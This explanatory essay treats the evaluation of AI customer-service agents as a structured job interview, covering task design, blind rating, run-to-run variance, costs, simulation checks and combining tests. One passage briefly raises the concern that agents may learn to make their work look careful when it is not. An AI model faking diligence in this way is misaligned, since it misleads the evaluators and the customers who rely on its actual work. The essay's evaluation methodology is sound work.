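Developers keep most of their records private, so a company that wants to know how an AI system will handle its work has to test it. Most people start with a few favourite prompts. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (One Useful Thing, November 2025), Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that this can be enough for individuals, but organisations should put a model through something closer to a rigorous job interview.

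### Trying a model out

Mollick asks every new image model for an otter on a plane. He also gives models a writing exercise about a character who is holding a newborn and has only 47 words left to speak in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words, and GPT-5 Thinking sometimes put elaborate metaphors ahead of the story. Such prompts can reveal obvious differences, but Mollick acknowledges that the results depend on chance, the wording of the prompt and the tester's feelings.

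Mollick also asked several models to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times with each model. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but ratings differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 scored it lower. Mollick himself would have given it 2 at most, and he warns that a model that consistently rates ideas 3 or 4 points higher will steer a company in a different direction.

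Repeating the question makes it unlikely that the differences came from one unusual answer. But ten answers about one idea can't show whether a model tends to rate risky businesses highly. Testing that would take many different ideas. Nobody knows the correct rating, either. This is also a static test, although Mollick calls it an interview.

Mollick's example of a rigorous interview is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote projects that take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts completed them, and a third group graded the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The tasks and grading are well designed, but as he describes it, the process ends with the graders, so it doesn't show how the work would have turned out for a client.

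### What makes an interview structured

Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, work from a list of 15 components of structure, seven about the questions and eight about the scoring. They checked 104 interviews described in the research literature and found that a typical one used about six. These seven translate most directly to AI:

| Component | Interviews using it | Rule for testing an AI system |
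|---|---|---|
| Questions based on a job analysis | 71% | Draw the tasks from records of the real work |
| Same questions for everyone | 74% | Give every system the same tasks, data and policy |
| Limited follow-ups | 27% | Decide in advance what the customer will reveal, and when |
| Anchored rating scales | 66% | Describe what earns each score |
| Several interviewers | 45% | Have at least two raters score separately |
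| Control of other information | 17% | Hide the system's name and benchmark scores from raters |
| Combining scores by formula | 11% | Set the weights before seeing any results |

The evidence for anchored scales is fairly good. Levashina and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which interviews with anchored scales had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for those without. Agreement between raters was also slightly higher (0.77 versus 0.73), but that alone would raise the validity only to about 0.27, so most of the gain must come from something else. The anchors may keep raters focused on the job, or researchers who write anchors may also write better questions.

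Follow-ups are the hardest component to transfer, because an interactive test consists largely of follow-ups, and there is little research on them. In the 2007 study where follow-up questions increased faking, applicants said afterwards that they had picked up hints from the questions about which answers mattered. Levashina and colleagues therefore recommend neutral follow-ups, planned in advance and used equally with everyone. They also recommend using them only when an answer is clearly inadequate or the applicant is shy. If an agent loses track of the conversation, a simulated customer could say "I still need help with my return", but shouldn't ask "Don't you need to look up my order?"

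### Choosing a refund agent

Suppose a shop with 100,000 customer conversations a month is choosing among five agents. Before testing, it writes down its criterion, the share of requests an agent settles correctly in its first three months. Staff will judge this from the order database and the refund policy 30 days after each request, when most mistakes should have been discovered. The shop also lists failures it won't accept even once, such as revealing another customer's address.

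Each candidate is a model in a scaffold, and a common objection to interactive tests is that they don't separate the effects of the two. Xuan and colleagues reply that testers should keep the scaffold constant when comparing models, but treat it as part of what they are testing when comparing products. This answers the objection for the shop, which is buying a product, but helps less with comparing models, since even a shared scaffold can favour one of them.

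The scaffold around a model can affect an agent's score more than the model itself does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks under 432 configurations. On the three tasks where they could compare these effects, the information the agent received about the task affected its score more than the size of the model did. With Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect. A shop might therefore gain more from explaining its policy clearly than from changing models. It can check this by testing two models, each with both the old and the new instructions.

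The shop then draws 400 tasks from its recent requests, after removing personal details. If disputes make up only 5% of requests but cause the most expensive mistakes, it can include 100 disputes and then weight the results to match real traffic. An agent that settles 90% of ordinary requests and 50% of disputes would settle 80% of these tasks, but the weighted estimate for real traffic is 88%.

Two employees independently work out the correct outcome of each task, and the shop rewrites any task on which they disagree. For some tasks, the correct outcome is a refusal. The shop also tests two dummy agents, one that does nothing and one that grants every refund. If either scores well, the tasks need revising.

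### How many tasks and how many repeats

All five candidates first do the tasks with simulated customers. The shop has to decide whether to run many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(n·k)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If the shop can afford a fixed number of conversations, n·k is fixed and so is the second term. Only more tasks will reduce the first. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends more tasks with fewer runs each.

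Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, and its success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Running 400 tasks once gives a standard error of 2 points, while running 50 tasks eight times, also 400 runs, gives about 4.4. The shop still needs some repeats to measure consistency, so it runs all 400 tasks once and 50 of them another seven times.

Repeated runs matter more when a test has only a few tasks. In Wiedmann and colleagues' study, 42% of configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, so the reliability of a single run, r, is 0.461. Averaging k runs raises reliability to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Five runs give about 0.81, which is why the researchers recommend about five.

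Even a large benchmark gives noisy scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied when the models' "temperature" was set to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

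A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) ordered the best-value agents on seven benchmarks by cost, and 27 of the 35 accuracy gains from one agent to the next were too uncertain to confirm statistically. The shop should drop only candidates that are clearly behind, by about 6 points or more.

### Is it worth the cost?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. At that price, the shop's 3,750 simulated conversations would cost about $6,900, but actual costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that a single task on one coding benchmark cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold.

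The staff time may cost more than the computing. Writing and checking 400 tasks at an hour each would take 400 hours, although the shop could reuse the tasks to test later candidates. If the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month, an agent that settles 5% more requests correctly would produce 5,000 more correct outcomes. A shop with 200 conversations a month would gain only ten, so it would be better off with a few dozen tasks and close supervision after launch.

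Xuan and colleagues accept that interactive tests are expensive, and recommend them only when the claim being tested depends on interaction. They also point out that testers already record the agent's steps in many tests but ignore them, so they could learn more from the same runs. But Xuan and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance whether a claim depends on interaction. In the smart-glasses experiment, the live format made a big difference to preventing mistakes but little to choosing between options, and the researchers had to run both versions to measure this.

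Nubank, a digital bank, has used simulation to screen its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* describes how the bank sets a screening criterion, tests the current agent and each candidate with the same simulated customers, and allows a candidate into a live trial only if it meets the criterion. The bank tested 29 configurations of models with downloadable weights in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In the live trial, the winning configuration raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

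To check the simulator, Nubank compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four earlier versions of an agent. The average scores from the two sources correlated highly, but four versions is a very small sample, and some of the researchers work for the simulator's vendor. The bank ran live trials only on candidates that had passed the screening, so we don't know how many good ones the screening rejected.

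### Real people and blind scoring

The shop's two best candidate agents then talk to people who resemble its customers, including older people and speakers of different dialects. Each agent has 360 conversations of about nine minutes, which takes 108 hours in total. As calculated earlier, that many conversations is enough to detect a 10-point difference reliably. If the difference is smaller, the shop can reasonably choose the cheaper agent. The people get the same tasks as the simulated customers, so the shop can also measure how much the simulation inflated the scores.

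A program checks the final state of the order database. Two raters separately read the transcript and tool calls without knowing which agent produced them. On their scale for confirming refunds, an agent might score 1 if it issues the refund without telling the customer, 3 if it states the amount but doesn't wait for an answer, and 5 if it states the item, amount and card and waits for a yes.

Some critics consider such scores subjective and would count only the final outcome. Xuan and colleagues respond that counting only outcomes is also a choice, because it treats every route to success as equally good. They would report the outcome, the process and the risks separately. Another objection is that agents may learn to make their work look careful when it isn't. Xuan and colleagues would therefore score what the agent does. For instance, a test of error recovery could make one of the shop's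 tools fail and score whether the agent repairs the order, ignoring any apology.

These rules are sensible, but they don't show which parts of the process are worth scoring. Xuan and colleagues write that poor processes often predict unreliable behaviour in deployment, but present no data on this. The shop should therefore treat its process scores as provisional until it compares them with real results.

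Testers also need to record everything that could affect a score, including the exact model versions, the simulated customer's instructions, the policy text, the starting database and the maximum number of messages. They also need to record how they calculated costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that a run with a published cost of $489.29 came to $41.76 when recalculated. The difference came from how the original figure had counted reused text. *AstaBench* (2025) uses a frozen price list so that price changes don't distort comparisons.

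With good records, the shop can reasonably expect to reproduce its conclusion, such as that one agent is clearly better at handling disputes. The conversations won't repeat exactly, because people and models both vary.

### Checking the test against real results

After the test, the shop sends each finalist a random 5% of real requests, with a cap on refunds and an easy way for customers to reach a person. After three months, staff who don't know which agent handled a request grade a random sample of 400 per agent. If the test predicted 88% for one agent and 84% for the other, and the real figures are 80% and 76%, the test got the difference right but overstated both by 8 points, which the shop can allow for next time.

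Two agents are too few to calculate a useful correlation, so the shop should keep the predictions and results from every round and combine them. It could also give rejected candidates a small share of low-risk requests. This would limit range restriction, the distortion that comes from having results only for the agents it selected.

### What a second test adds

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, replaced GPT-5.4 in customer service with its own smaller model. The company tests each new version in simulated conversations and scores them on whether the agent completed the case and whether a separate inspection finds errors in the transcript. If the combined score is good enough, the company runs a live comparison with GPT-5.4.

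| Measure | Keeta's first version | Keeta's latest version | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 94.1% | about 96.8% |
| Error rate on inspection | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Average of cases passed and error-free rate | 93.3 | 96.07 | 96.10 |
| Live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | – |

The 96.8% follows from the combined scores that Jiang and colleagues report, assuming those scores are simple averages. The latest version looks worse than GPT-5.4 on simulated cases alone and much better on errors alone. The combined score puts them level, close to the result with real customers, and correctly places the first version behind. This is encouraging, but it comes from versions of a single model that the company had trained to avoid the errors its inspections found.

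Hiring research offers a general way to calculate the gain. If two tests have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate with each other at r₁₂, the best weighted combination has a validity of R, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

An equivalent form makes it clearer what the second test contributes:

R² = r₁² + (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

The first term is what the first test explains on its own. In the second term, r₁r₁₂ is the validity the second test would have if it predicted performance only through its overlap with the first, so only validity beyond that is new information.

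Take a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and a mental ability test with 0.31:

| Correlation between the tests | Combined validity | Top-half scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 0.74 | 0.42 | 64% |

Levashina and colleagues note that structured interviews often add to what ability tests predict because the two are usually only weakly correlated. If the correlation were 0.20, for example, adding the ability test would raise the validity from 0.42 to 0.48. An employer choosing 50 of 100 applicants would then get about 33 above-average performers instead of 32. If the correlation were 0.74, adding the ability test would not improve the prediction.

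An evaluation should avoid combining several similar benchmarks. A third coding benchmark, for example, will probably add little to the first two. A test that measures something different, such as how an agent deals with confused customers, adds more even if it is a weaker predictor on its own.

The formula assumes that the tester knows the best weights, and a handful of agents is far too few to estimate them. But putting both tests on the same scale and adding the scores works almost as well here, with a validity of 0.47 instead of 0.48.

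Averaging is a bad idea for failures that the shop can't accept. An agent that reveals a customer's address shouldn't be able to make up for it by handling exchanges quickly. The shop should keep the results of its adversarial probing out of the average and require the agent to pass that testing separately.

### What static tests still do best

The shop can use static questions to ask about every clause of its policy, including rules that come up once a year and would probably be missing from a sample of 400 requests. This is practical because a static question needs only one reply, while a refund conversation needs many messages and tool calls.

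Static tests are also better for checking the effect of a small change. If the shop rewrites one paragraph of the agent's instructions and asks the same questions before and after, any difference comes from the change or from randomness in the agent's answers. In a simulated conversation, the customer's messages also vary, so the shop needs more runs to detect the same effect.

The same applies to tracking an agent over months. When a provider retires the model that plays the customer, the shop can't tell whether a change in score comes from the agent or from the replacement model. A private set of fixed questions doesn't have this problem, provided the shop updates the correct answers when its policy changes and keeps the grading method the same.

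Static questions can also help explain a failure in conversation. If an agent issues a refund after the deadline, the shop can ask it directly what the deadline is, preferably in free text. An agent that gets this wrong probably needs clearer instructions. If it knows the deadline but gives in when a customer pleads, restating the rule may not help, and the shop should look at how the agent handles pressure.
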